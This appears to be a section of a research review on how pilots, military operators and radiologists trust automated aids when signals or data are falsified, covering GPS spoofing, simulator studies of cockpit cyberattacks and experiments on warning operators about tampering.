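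Fighter pilots did better in an experiment by Joseph Lyons and colleagues, described in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024). Thirteen experienced pilots used a realistic cockpit simulator. In each of six scenarios, a pilot watched four drones for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included an unreliable drone. Dealing with it raised the pilots' workload, but their trust in the other three drones did not fall significantly. The researchers had also given some drones different names and abilities to make them easier to tell apart, but this had no clear effect.

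With only 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate pull-down effect, and Lyons said the result needed replication. If the result holds, the pilots' experience may explain it. The task may also have helped them judge each drone separately, since a misbehaving drone is visibly a separate aircraft. A crew finds it harder to separate a bad identification code from a good altitude reading when both appear on one console.

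Keeping trust specific to each unit is right when the faults are unrelated. If a sensor breaks on one drone, that is almost no evidence about the other three. But if all four run the same software and an attacker has altered it, an error by one drone is evidence against them all, including those that have behaved perfectly so far. The pilots' habit would then leave them too trusting, and the students' tendency to spread their distrust would be closer to correct. A crew needs to know what the units have in common to tell which response is right, because the drone's behaviour alone isn't enough.

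### Stated trust and actual use

These experiments would be easier to apply if people used aids in proportion to the trust they reported. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested whether they do in a study for the US Army with 17 military aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators handled four tasks at once in a computer simulation and could hand any of them over to automation. They filled in one questionnaire about their general trust in automation beforehand, and another about their trust in this system after each of four five-minute trials.

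Aviators who trusted automation more in general also reported more trust in this system, but neither trust score predicted how much they used it. They also used it about equally whether it was 70 or 90 per cent reliable, an insensitivity that Lee and See call poor resolution.

The task mattered much more. Aviators chose to automate resource management in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were more likely to accept the system's prompts to switch automation on when their workload was high. This fits Lee and See's older point that workload affects behaviour independently of trust.

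Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate link between trust and use, and five minutes may be too short for people to notice a difference in reliability. This automation also took over whole tasks, while a decision aid only advises. Chung and Yang did find a link in their larger sample, where the people with the lowest trust checked the detector's advice most. The results may differ because Chung and Yang measured trust after every trial and because checking had an obvious drawback.

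These recent experiments mostly confirm older results. Like participants in earlier work, the West Point cadets sometimes followed wrong advice that they could have checked, and the aviators' behaviour again differed from their stated trust. But the cadets' advice was prepared in advance and only described as coming from an AI, and the aviators' automation had preset error rates. Neither experiment tested how people respond to a current model that can explain its answer or reply to an objection.

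The questionnaires can mix low trust in an aid's accuracy with suspicion that someone has tampered with it, which matters once manipulation is possible. Ranes and colleagues used a standard 12-item checklist, and Yang and colleagues gave an adapted version at the end of their picture experiment. The items cover whether the system is dependable and reliable, but also whether it is deceptive and whether the person is suspicious of its intentions. Researchers often combine the answers into a single score, so a low score can reflect either kind of distrust.

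## What do pilots do when their warning systems are fed false signals?

The aids in those experiments were not under attack, but airline pilots have met falsified warnings in two settings. In a simulator, researchers attacked three cockpit systems and recorded what the pilots did. On ordinary flights, military transmitters have been feeding airliners false satellite-navigation signals since the autumn of 2023, and these often set off terrain warnings. The evidence from these flights is much less exact than the simulator's half-hour record of decisions, but it gives some indication of what happens when false warnings become routine.

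### Thirty pilots and a false terrain alarm

For *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues recruited 30 airline pilots who were qualified on the Airbus A320 or had recently moved from it to a larger Airbus. Each pilot flew the same half-hour route four times, alone, in a simulator built from two gaming computers. The first flight was for practice. During each of the other three, the researchers simulated false radio signals reaching one safety system, then interviewed the pilot and explained the attack. The pilots knew the study was about cyber attacks on aircraft, but not which systems the researchers would attack or when.

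Real attackers would not need much equipment, because these systems accept radio signals without authenticating the sender. Smith and colleagues estimate that a high-end set-up would cost under $15,000.

One attack targeted the ground proximity warning system, which alerts the crew when the aircraft gets dangerously close to terrain. The system measures height with a radio altimeter, which times a signal reflected from the ground, so false pulses can make the ground seem to rise quickly. In the simulator, the "pull up" alarm sounded at about 500 feet on the final approach to Birmingham.

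Twenty of the 30 pilots abandoned the landing and climbed away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. Most reacted before the aircraft had descended another 100 feet, and they described the choice as automatic. The other ten landed. Seven of them had judged the alarm false, and five said good weather let them disregard it.

The alarm sounded again on the second approach, and this time only one of the 20 went around. Eight landed with the alarm sounding and 11 switched the system off. The last pilot switched it off before a third approach, so 12 of the 30 ended the flight without it. (One passage of the paper gives 18, but its table of actions and another passage both give 12.)

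A single false alarm changed the response of 19 of the 20 pilots. This was reasonable, because the first approach had shown them flat ground and a runway where they expected it. Most of the 12 who switched the system off said they were sure of their position. But the attack falsified only one of the system's several kinds of alert. Switching it off silenced the others too, whereas the eight pilots who put up with the noise could still have heard them.

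The simulator may have made the alarm easier to recognize as false. It played the warning but left the altimeter reading on the display unchanged, whereas a real attack would probably have falsified the reading too.

### Obeying orders from aircraft that do not exist

The traffic collision avoidance system queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out whether any of them will come too close. It first gives a traffic advisory, which points out the other aircraft. If the gap keeps closing, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold the current vertical speed. Pilots must obey a resolution advisory within seconds. In this attack, false signals made up to ten non-existent aircraft appear to fly towards each pilot during one flight.

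Of the 30 pilots, 29 followed every order while the system was on its full setting. On average, the pilots obeyed 4.5 false orders before turning it down to traffic advisories only. Twenty-six reduced the alert level, and 11 of those ended on standby, where the system no longer detects other aircraft. Of the four who left it on full, three believed the orders were false but thought turning them off was riskier. The fourth did not know that the simulator offered the lower setting.

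Some of the pilots said they normally get at most one resolution advisory a year. Several within half an hour are strong evidence that something is wrong with the system, and most pilots worked out that the other aircraft were not real. They kept obeying partly because the rules require it and partly because ignoring a real advisory could kill everyone on board. One pilot described the system as "crying wolf" but could not refuse to obey it. A log of the pilots' actions would have shown them relying heavily on the system after they had largely stopped trusting it.

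Obeying a false collision warning was also risky, because a sudden climb can bring an aircraft close to real traffic, set off alarms in other cockpits and injure people who are not wearing seat belts. Of the three attacks, the false collision warnings worried the pilots most, and 28 of them thought the attack had made the flight less safe. Six made extra manoeuvres to avoid the false traffic, and two turned back to the departure airport. There was no checklist for false collision warnings, so each pilot had to improvise.

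Limiting the system to traffic advisories worked poorly here, though it looks like a good compromise. That setting stops the system's orders but still gives the pilot traffic information, which the attack had also falsified. The pilots who then switched to standby did so after about three more false advisories on average.

Many of the pilots checked with air traffic control, and the controllers could see no other aircraft nearby. That check was only partly independent, because much of what controllers see also comes from transponder replies, which an attacker with enough equipment might forge too.

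### Selective distrust of the landing guidance

The instrument landing system guides an aircraft to the runway with two radio signals. The localiser shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the centreline, and the glideslope shows whether it is above or below the descent path. In the third attack, a false glideslope led to a point about two kilometres too far along the runway, so a pilot who followed it flew about 350 feet too high. No alarm sounded, and the rate of descent was normal. The clearest sign of trouble came from the lights beside the runway that show pilots whether they are too high or too low.

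Four pilots noticed the error, corrected by eye and landed. The other 26 broke off the approach, on average at 930 feet and just over a mile from touchdown, which left them about a minute. They then had to choose another way to land.

| Guidance used for the next approach | Pilots | Relation to the false signal |
|---|---|---|
| Area navigation, based on GPS | 9 | Separate system |
| Localiser without the glideslope | 8 | Other half of the same landing system |
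| The pilot's own view of the runway | 6 | No signal needed |
| Instructions from a controller using radar | 2 | Separate system |
| An older type of radio beacon | 1 | Separate system |

The eight pilots who kept the localiser distrusted their instruments selectively. They had worked out that only the vertical guidance was wrong, so they stopped using it and kept using the lateral guidance, which was sound. The crew of *Vincennes* had similarly needed to distinguish one doubtful reading from the rest of the system.

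Eleven pilots turned to GPS or a radar controller and gave up the whole landing system because they could not tell which part had failed. They lost little, since airports usually offer several ways to land. A pilot who gives up the collision warning has no comparable substitute.

The eight pilots were right about the localiser, but their reasoning suits a fault better than an attack. Someone who can forge the glideslope may be able to forge the localiser with similar equipment. Smith and colleagues point out that attacking several systems costs more and is easier to detect, so the pilots still had some reason to trust the localiser, though less than after an ordinary fault. In clear weather they could check it by looking at the runway. The nine pilots who switched to GPS chose a source this attacker had not tampered with, but in a region where GPS spoofing is common, that signal might have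 been false too.

### The limits of the simulator study

Good visibility helped the pilots in all three attacks, and several said the false glideslope would have been much harder to detect in fog. Smith and colleagues designed the attacks to disrupt flights, not to destroy aircraft. A glideslope that led to a point short of the runway would have been more dangerous than one that led too far along it, because the approach could look normal until very late.

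The pilots had no second crew member and used generic controls, and 26 of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by the set-up. They also expected some kind of attack, which Smith and colleagues think made them more alert than an ordinary crew. All the pilots faced the attacks in the same order and received an explanation after each, so what they learned from one attack may have affected how they responded to the next.

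The researchers measured trust only during each flight, so they could not tell whether it recovered by the next day. More importantly, every alarm they triggered was false, so the study shows how quickly pilots stopped obeying false warnings but not how many would then have missed a real one.

### How GPS spoofing sets off a terrain warning

Modern airliners carry an enhanced terrain warning system whose look-ahead function compares the aircraft's position and GPS altitude with a stored terrain map. If the GPS altitude is false, the computer may calculate that a safely cruising aircraft is about to hit a mountain.

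The *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) is the most detailed account of the problem. It was published by OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in international flight operations, and 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials took part. They found that spoofing severely affects the look-ahead function but not the older, basic warnings, which use the radio altimeter. Like the eight pilots with the localiser, a well-informed crew could therefore doubt one part of the system and still believe the other.

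The two warnings are hard to tell apart in a few seconds because they sound alike. The basic alarm in the simulator was "Terrain, terrain, pull up", and the look-ahead alarm that pilots describe is "Terrain ahead, pull up". OPSGROUP was concerned that crews would start taking the basic warnings less seriously too.

Crews usually notice jamming at once, because it drowns out the satellite signals and the receiver stops working. During spoofing the receiver keeps working, and the cockpit may show a false position with no indication that anything is wrong. Spoofing can also suppress a warning the crew needs. IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a leaflet from the international federation of airline pilots' associations, tells crews to consider both false terrain warnings and missing ones.

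Almost all of this spoofing comes from armed forces trying to misdirect drones, missiles or ships, and airliners pick up the same signals. OPSGROUP found no case of a direct attack on a civil aircraft. The spoofing is deliberate, but nobody timed the false "pull up" warnings to do the most harm to a crew.

### Why the effects last

The false warnings often come long after the aircraft has left the spoofed area. One reason lies in how a GPS receiver works. To calculate its position it needs to know each satellite's orbit, which it downloads from the satellite and stores until the data expire. OPSGROUP describes how this can go wrong:

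1. Inside the spoofed area, the receiver stores false orbits for satellites that are really below the horizon. The spoofer often sets the time a few hours ahead, so the false data carry a late expiry time.
2. The aircraft leaves the area. The receiver locks on to the real satellites overhead, and its position looks correct again.
3. An hour or more later, the satellites with false stored orbits rise. The stored data have not expired, so the receiver keeps them and combines genuine signals with false orbits.
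4. As the good satellites set, the calculated position gets steadily worse.

OPSGROUP presents this as a worst case, but thinks it may explain what happened to United Airlines flight 83 from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024. Spoofing affected the aircraft early in the flight, and its recorded track stayed erratic for the rest of the flight.

Satellite navigation receivers have a built-in integrity check that looks for a satellite that disagrees with the rest. Its designers meant it to catch a single faulty satellite, so it finds nothing wrong if every signal is false and they all agree.

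The terrain warning system can also keep malfunctioning after good GPS signals return. IFALPA warns that some effects may appear even on the aircraft's next flight. IATA, the airlines' international trade association, found in data from about 370,000 flights that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover after interference (*GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment*, 2026).

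A crew may hear a false terrain warning while landing at a quiet airport, hours after passing a war zone. The instruments may not show beforehand that the warning system has become less reliable.

### How many flights are affected?

Published figures count different things, so they don't form a single trend.

| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July to 15 August 2024 | 41,000 flights | Flights affected by spoofing (OPSGROUP) |
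| 2023 to 2025 | Up 193 per cent | Reported spoofing incidents (IATA) |
| 2023 to 2025 | Up 67 per cent | Reported jamming events (IATA) |
| 2025, provisional | 57.1 per 1,000 flights | Recorded losses of GPS signal (IATA) |
| 2026 | About 900 flights a day | Flights affected by GPS interference (Hunt) |

The first figure comes from a period when the number of spoofed flights per day rose rapidly, from about 300 in the first half of 2024 to about 1,500. The increases in reports up to 2025 come from IATA's summary of its annual safety report (2026). The estimate for 2026 comes from Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks interference, and appears in Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (2026).

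Signal losses recorded by IATA doubled from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, then barely rose in 2025. These figures come from aircraft data, so they don't depend on crews filing reports, but they don't include false signals. The faster growth in spoofing appears only in reports, which are less reliable. Some crews told OPSGROUP they had stopped reporting because spoofing was so common.

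Interference remains widespread. On 25 November 2026, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, listed the 43 regions of airspace most affected in the previous week, with Ankara first, and marked spoofing in six of them. Interference also occurs far from any front line. *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) reported a serious disruption on 9 November.

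OPSGROUP called the number of false terrain warnings "astounding" but gave no total. One air traffic control centre sent it 2,021 reports of interference from the first seven months of 2024. Of these, 36 mentioned a terrain warning and eight described an aircraft climbing without clearance. These counts are probably too low, because controllers may never hear about a warning that a crew ignores.

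On 27 July 2025, both GPS units on a Supernova Airlines Boeing 737 failed near Tel Aviv and a "pull up" warning sounded. The aircraft then stayed on the ground for a week, according to RNT Foundation's *“PULL UP, PULL UP!” yet again* (2025), which relays a report from The Aviation Herald. The foundation, which campaigns for more robust navigation systems, had no doubt that interference was responsible. A double failure alone doesn't show whether the interference was jamming or spoofing.

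### When false warnings become normal

OPSGROUP's greatest safety concern was about this terrain warning system, which had helped make collisions with the ground very rare over several decades. The workgroup reported that crews now heard so many false warnings that they had become suspicious of them and reacted late. It called this a "normalization of deviance", meaning that people gradually accept departures from a safety rule as normal.

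Other aviation bodies have since given similar warnings. IFALPA thinks a pilot who has had a false warning may be tempted to disregard a real one later. Its president, Ron Hay, told Hunt that the "true danger" was that pilots were getting used to the alarms. Hunt also quotes a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide, which warns that crews who lose trust in cockpit systems can find it hard to regain. RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) notes that the FAA guide also lists delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects on pilots.

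The concern is plausible and consistent with the simulator results, in which nearly all the pilots who obeyed the first false terrain alarm disregarded the second. But the evidence from real flights consists mainly of crew reports and expert opinion. About 70 per cent of the nearly 2,000 crew members who answered OPSGROUP's survey rated their concern about safety as very high or extreme. However, people who are worried about spoofing are more likely to answer such a survey, and it measured concern rather than reaction time. Hay had not experienced spoofing himself and was repeating what colleagues had told him. Nobody in these sources measured how quickly crews respond to genuine warnings before and after repeated false ones.

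Some pilots and airlines are less alarmed. Finnair's chief flight instructor told Hunt that interference was a daily nuisance that crews could manage, although one of the airline's flights to northern Norway needed a second landing attempt on 6 April 2026. Hay himself considered it an operational headache but no reason for passengers to worry.

### Reported risk and actual accidents

Neither of the two fatal crashes often cited in discussions of GPS interference shows a crew ignoring a real warning because of earlier false ones.

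On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines jet approaching Grozny in fog lost GPS, and its crew reported "pull up" warnings. After two failed attempts to land, they turned back. The aircraft lost its main flight controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's president later said that Russian air defence missiles had exploded near it. Figuet told Hunt that interference was not the main cause of the crash but had stopped the crew from landing at Grozny. If so, it kept them in dangerous airspace for longer, a serious effect but a different one from making pilots wrongly distrust their warnings.

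The second crash happened on 14 May 2026, when a King Air C90 went down on its way to Ruidoso, New Mexico, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. NPR's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) describes the aircraft as a medical flight that hit mountains at night after the jamming had knocked out its GPS. However, according to FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S*, the preliminary official report confirms the jamming but does not establish how far it contributed. Jamming also makes pilots lose a signal, which is a different problem from receiving a false one.

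IATA's summary of the 51 airline accidents in 2025 does not attribute any of them to interference. That is only mildly reassuring, because fatal accidents are so rare that interference could have greatly increased the risk without yet causing a clear case. Over the past five years, there has been about one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights. At that rate, 900 affected flights a day, or about 330,000 a year, would result in one fatal accident roughly every 17 years. Even if interference made those flights ten times as dangerous, there would still be more years without a fatal accident than with one.

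The lesser effects are better documented. OPSGROUP collected reports of aircraft turning off course, climbing without clearance and coming too close to other traffic. Several crews reported nearly landing on the wrong parallel runway because the false position had shifted the map on their display.

### Is it a mistake to ignore a warning that is usually false?

The FAA slide deck *GPS Interference* says pilots must choose between ignoring the alerts and carrying out the mandatory evasive manoeuvre. It lists two basic principles, to trust the instruments and to follow standard procedures, but a crew that knows its terrain warning is probably false can't comfortably do either.

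In cruise, the crew should usually ignore a terrain warning and keep flying level, because the warning is almost certainly false and obeying it could be dangerous. An airliner at 35,000 feet is about 6,000 feet above the summit of Everest, so the warning can be true only if the aircraft is far lower than the crew thinks. The crew can check their altitude on the pressure altimeter, which doesn't use GPS. Aircraft have little speed to spare at that height, and some crews told OPSGROUP that climbing in response to a false warning had quickly brought them dangerously close to a stall. A climb could also injure people standing in the cabin or bring the aircraft too close to traffic overhead, and the collision avoidance system suppresses some of its commands while a pilot is responding to a terrain warning.

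The answer changes on approach, where the ground is close. Suppose that in a heavily spoofed region only one approach warning in 1,000 is genuine, and that ignoring it would destroy the aircraft. Crews that obeyed every warning would make 999 unnecessary go-arounds to prevent one crash. Based on Smith and colleagues' fuel figures for a Boeing 737, each would cost about $216 at 2019 prices, or roughly $216,000 in all. That is very little compared with the loss of an airliner full of people, so by the cost threshold, a warning that is false 99.9 per cent of the time can still be worth obeying.

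An unnecessary go-around uses fuel, and it is a demanding manoeuvre when several systems are already failing. False warnings have also caused go-arounds from as high as 4,000 feet, which crews seldom practise. But in this example, these risks would outweigh the benefit only if about one unnecessary go-around in 1,000 ended in a comparable crash.

Spoofing also makes a warning on approach more likely to be genuine, because the false signals that trigger the alarm can shift the navigation map and lead the aircraft off its route without the crew noticing. A crew that blames every alarm on spoofing may overlook that the aircraft is off course. A few miles of error rarely bring an airliner near the ground in cruise, but they could on an approach through a valley.

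A false alarm may sound on every approach, and a crew that goes around each time will run low on fuel. A second alarm doesn't prove that the first was false, because a genuine warning will also repeat if the aircraft flies the same wrong path towards the same hill. The first go-around mainly gives the crew time to check their position without GPS, using aids such as the instrument landing system, a controller's radar or a clear view of the ground.

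Whether ignoring a terrain warning is a mistake depends on whether the crew can check the aircraft's position. The standard procedures that Smith and colleagues describe let a crew below 1,000 feet disregard the alarm if it is completely certain of its position. The ten pilots who landed on the first approach were flying over flat ground towards a runway they could see. A crew that gets the same alarm in cloud among mountains should climb, even if it also suspects spoofing.

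The two situations therefore call for opposite responses to almost identically worded warnings. Pilots who regularly cross spoofed airspace mostly practice ignoring the warning in cruise, where that is the right response. On an approach in cloud, they may have only a few seconds to act on it instead.

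## Does telling operators about a possible attack help them?

Warning operators that someone may be tampering with their aid takes little effort, but they may then reject sound advice along with the tampered advice. A study has to count both to show whether the warning helped. The 30 airline pilots who faced false alarms in a simulator all knew that the study was about cyberattacks, so their behaviour can't show what a warning adds. A few other experiments are more useful here, though most are small and several are more than 20 years old.

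### Better judgement or more rejection?

Psychologists separate these two effects with signal detection theory. Applied here, the theory assumes that all advice seems odd to the operator to some degree, and that tampered advice seems odder on average, though some sound advice seems odder than some tampered advice. The operator rejects any advice whose oddness exceeds a threshold. Discrimination (d′) is the difference in average oddness between tampered and sound advice, measured in standard deviations. Response bias is the operator's general readiness to reject advice, which depends on the threshold.

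Researchers can calculate discrimination from two counts:

d′ = z(share of tampered advice rejected) − z(share of sound advice rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the operator can't tell tampered advice from sound advice at all.

Suppose an operator has a d′ of 1 and a threshold 1.5 standard deviations above the average for sound advice. A warning could change this operator's behaviour in two different ways.

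| | Tampered advice rejected | Sound advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 31% | 7% |
| The warning lowers the threshold to 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| The warning raises d′ to 2 | 69% | 7% |

Detection more than doubles in both cases. In the second row, the operator is no better at telling tampered advice from sound advice, but is more inclined to reject everything. If a study reports only how many manipulations people caught, readers can't tell the second row from the third.

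### The Buffalo programme

Researchers at the State University of New York at Buffalo studied military personnel who use computerised aids that an enemy may have corrupted. *Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making* (Llinas, Drury and colleagues, 1998) covers the first phase of this work, which ran from 1996 to 1997.

One proposal is to study trust with a "lens model", in which the operator must infer an aid's trustworthiness from cues such as how predictable and dependable it seems. Researchers can compare how the operator uses those cues with how well the cues indicate trustworthiness.

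In the second phase, the group developed a questionnaire for measuring trust in automation, and later experimenters have used it widely. The group concluded that trust and distrust were opposites that one scale could measure, which helps explain why the questionnaire mixes doubts about reliability with suspicion of deceit.

An experiment in the third phase tested whether the cause of a failure matters to the operator. Participants used an aid described as sabotaged, as having a hardware or software failure, or as having a fault with no stated cause. According to *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000), the results gave "some support" to the group's framework. A later Air Force thesis said the results indicated that the cause of a fault may affect both trust and use. This is weak evidence that people treat sabotage differently from an ordinary fault,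 and it does not show whether they can tell the two apart unaided, as an operator facing a real attack would have to.

### What a warning costs when the aid is sound

For the thesis *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (2002), Daly ran a computer simulation in which 40 Air Force officers and cadets played weapons directors, who guide fighters from a radar aircraft. An automated agent recommended which aircraft to send against which target. Participants could accept its recommendations or direct the aircraft by hand, which took at least three mouse clicks.

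Half of the participants read in a briefing that the system had suffered an attack, which left the display working correctly but made the agent's recommendations about 15 per cent less effective and reliable. The other half read that all systems were working. Daly also gave half of each group about two and a half times as many aircraft to deal with as the other half. The equipment could not simulate a real attack, so the agent worked normally for everyone.

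| Workload | What the briefing said | Trust afterwards (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | All systems working | 4.7 | 82% |
| Low | Attack on the agent | 3.5 | 42% |
| High | All systems working | 4.9 | 84% |
| High | Attack on the agent | 3.4 | 62% |

Since nobody had altered the advice, the experiment measures only how much sound advice people rejected. A 15 per cent loss of reliability might justify participants rejecting about one in seven of the recommendations they would otherwise have accepted, if they could tell which ones were bad. At low workload they rejected about half, and one of the ten people in that group accepted none. The participants had only half an hour of practice, so their own judgement was probably less accurate than an agent that was still right most of the time.

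The harm may have been smaller than these figures suggest, because Daly analysed how often people accepted recommendations, not how well they defended their airspace. The briefing had told participants that they could trust the display, so instead of accepting a recommendation they could reasonably keep using the display and steer the aircraft by hand, perhaps giving the same order the agent had recommended.

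The warning lowered trust at both levels of workload, but it changed behaviour only about half as much when participants were busy. Busy participants went back to using an aid they still distrusted, probably because they couldn't keep up without it. If the recommendations had been corrupt, the people with the least time to check them would have followed most of them despite the warning.

An earlier thesis, *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust* (Fields, 2001), supports the same conclusion. In two command-and-control experiments, Fields manipulated the information that participants received. The attacks did not affect how far participants acted on the system's information. According to Daly, some said they had been too busy to contact a source that could have verified it, or had forgotten that they could. Fields also expected people to trust the system more if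 they believed that outside safeguards protected it, but they trusted it less, perhaps because hearing about protection reminded them of the threat.

### Looking for altered data

David Biros, who supervised both theses, also took part in a field experiment with professionals whose work depended on computer data. *Inside the Fence* (Biros, George and Zmud, 2005) compared several ways of warning them that someone might have manipulated the data.

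Traditional classroom training made no difference. Warning people that the data might be poor helped them find more of the manipulated items. Combining the warning with just-in-time training also improved detection, but it led people to flag more sound data too. Better detection made their work more accurate but slower, while false alarms were associated with less accurate work.

The result for the warning alone is the most encouraging in this literature, because Biros and colleagues mention a rise in false alarms only when the warning was combined with training. This is consistent with warned people getting better at telling false records from accurate ones. The most likely reason is that they had something to check and time to check it. Someone who takes a second look at a suspicious record can compare it with others and find evidence that an unwarned colleague would not have seen.

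The improvement started from a very low level, since even the best detectors found only 25 per cent of the manipulated data. How good that is depends on how often they wrongly flagged sound data. People who caught 25 per cent of the manipulated records and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the sound ones would have a d′ of about 1, but if they flagged 25 per cent of the sound ones too, they would be doing no better than guessing.

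George found a similar trade-off when people were judging messages instead of data. Iowa State University (2015) described a study in which he and his colleagues trained employees to recognise cues of deception in email. The trained employees questioned the sender's credibility more often, which helped in some cases but also produced more false alarms. George noted that people generally do no better than chance at detecting lies, and that training improves on this only slightly. Training therefore mainly changes how much people doubt messages overall.

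### Suspicion and an automatic alert

Warnings can also come from a monitor that watches for attacks while the operator works. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 32 Air Force officers operating an unmanned ground vehicle. Each officer went through eight scenarios, some of which included a cyberattack. The monitor, called a sentinel, sometimes raised an alert, though not always correctly.

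The officers' suspicion rose when an attack and an alert came together, but not when an alert came without an attack, so they did not simply believe the sentinel. They seem to have compared the false alerts with what the vehicle was doing and found nothing wrong. In the false-alert scenarios, 95.3 per cent of their responses were highly desirable by the researchers' standard, so false alerts rarely led to bad decisions in this experiment.

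When an attack came without an alert, the officers still became more suspicious and looked for more information, but they took longer to respond and disagreed more about what to do than when there was an alert. Of their responses, 17.2 per cent were less desirable, and the researchers classed 21.9 per cent as over-reliance on the system. These percentages correspond to 11 and 14 responses out of 64, which suggests that two of the eight scenarios involved an attack without an alert. So when the sentinel gave no alert, some officers were reassured even though the vehicle was under attack.

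Across the experiment, more suspicious officers made worse and slower decisions. This doesn't show that suspicion is harmful or that commanders should avoid arousing it. An unannounced attack makes people suspicious and is also difficult to handle, so suspicion and poor performance would go together even if suspicion did no harm. Suspicion might even have improved performance in the hard scenarios without raising it to the level seen in the easy ones.

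Part of the relationship also arises because Gay and colleagues included response time in their measure of performance, and looking for more evidence takes time. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on what the officers found and how urgent the decision was.

A fairer test would compare more and less suspicious officers within the same scenario. Better still, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the officers a reason for suspicion beforehand, then expose both halves to the same attacks. Daly used random groups in this way, but the study included no real attack on the aid.

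### Pilots warned by a controller

One experiment tested real and false warnings, with and without an attack. For *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) recruited 22 pilots to fly approaches to Munich by hand in a simulator and told them the study was about cockpit design.

The pilots had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before a radio beacon. For half of them, the researchers falsified the beacon's signal. When the aircraft was still eight miles away, the instrument needle swung round as it normally does over the beacon. Pilots would turn too early if they believed it. They could check their position against other beacons or fly below the clouds and look.

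Each pilot flew one approach with a warning and one without. In the warning, the controller said that the aircraft might be under a cyberattack that could have compromised its systems, then forbade further radio contact for security reasons. The controller didn't indicate which system was affected, and the pilots couldn't ask.

| | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked pilots who turned correctly | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
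| Other pilots who turned correctly | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Workload of attacked pilots (0 to 100) | 42 | 49 |
| Workload of other pilots (0 to 100) | 37 | 24 |

Of the 21 pilots in this analysis, 15 turned correctly with a warning, the same number as without one. Pilots made three more correct decisions after a true warning and three more wrong ones after a false warning, but neither change was statistically significant, so either could be due to chance.

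These counts allow a rough estimate of d′ if we treat a wrong turn by a pilot who was not under attack as a rejection of sound information. With a standard correction for the zero failures in one condition, d′ is about 1.5 without the warning and 1.0 with it, while the threshold drops from about 1.7 to 0.5. This is close to a pure change in response bias, but the estimate is very uncertain with so few pilots. Gontar and colleagues also think the false warning confused the three pilots who then went wrong. Those pilots may not have distrusted any particular instrument.

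The other measurements help explain why an ambiguous warning might do harm. A true warning made the pilots' work easier, apparently because it explained the needle's odd behaviour. A false one raised workload by about half because the pilots had to look for a problem that didn't exist.

False warnings also drew pilots' attention away from flying the aircraft, nearly as much as a real attack without a warning did. Eye-tracking covered 25 seconds, starting when the attack began for the attacked group. Pilots who had neither an attack nor a warning spent about 60 per cent of the measured viewing time on the basic instruments for speed, altitude and attitude. The share was 39 per cent among pilots given a false warning and 35 per cent among those attacked without a warning.

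The warning did not change average ratings of trust in the aircraft's systems, but the attack lowered them. Without a warning, the attacked group rated its trust at about 4 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for the others. A single false warning did not noticeably reduce trust, although the researchers expected repeated ones would.

Comparisons between attacked and unattacked pilots need some caution because the attacked pilots happened to have much more flying experience, averaging about 6,100 hours compared with about 950 for the others. Comparing the same pilots with and without a warning avoids this problem, though what they learned on one approach may have affected the next.

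More than half of the pilots who were attacked without a warning thought they had overshot the beacon and turned at once. Gontar and colleagues observed that pilots did not consider a cyberattack when they tried to explain what had happened. The pilots said afterwards that they needed the controller to tell them which components the attack affected and what the consequences might be.

### Radiologists and forged tumours

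Radiologists have less opportunity to check, because the altered image is usually their main evidence. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky et al., 2019) used AI to insert lung tumours into CT scans and remove real ones. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering accepted nearly all of the forgeries.

The researchers then told the readers about the attack and gave them more scans. The readers still accepted about 60 per cent of the inserted tumours and nearly 90 per cent of the removals as genuine. The warning therefore helped somewhat with inserted tumours but very little with removed ones. This makes sense because an inserted tumour gives a suspicious reader something to examine, while a removal leaves only what looks like healthy tissue.

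Three readers are too few to estimate how well radiologists in general would do. The fact that they accepted fewer forgeries also doesn't prove that they got better at recognising them, since they might have doubted more tumours of every kind. Dismissing a real tumour as a forgery may do more harm than accepting a fake, because a fake would often lead to further tests that could reveal the mistake.

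The forgeries also fooled a cancer-screening AI, so checking the same file with software would not have been an independent check. A new scan would be, provided the attacker could not alter it too.

### When does a warning improve judgement?

Stefano Grazioli's model of how people detect deception, which Gontar and colleagues use, helps explain the mixed results. A person first notices that something doesn't match expectations, then thinks of possible explanations, tests each one and combines the results into a verdict. A warning adds "someone is attacking the system" to the list of explanations. This helps a pilot who would otherwise have concluded that they had overshot the beacon. But the warning doesn't give the operator a way to test this explanation, and without a test the operator can only give it more weight and reject more advice, both good and bad.

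A warning should therefore help operators tell tampered advice from sound advice when it leads them to evidence that distinguishes the two and they have time to use it. The professionals checking data and the officers watching the ground vehicle probably had both. The radiologists had time but little evidence beyond the altered image. The pilots had other beacons, but they were flying by hand and didn't know which instrument to doubt.

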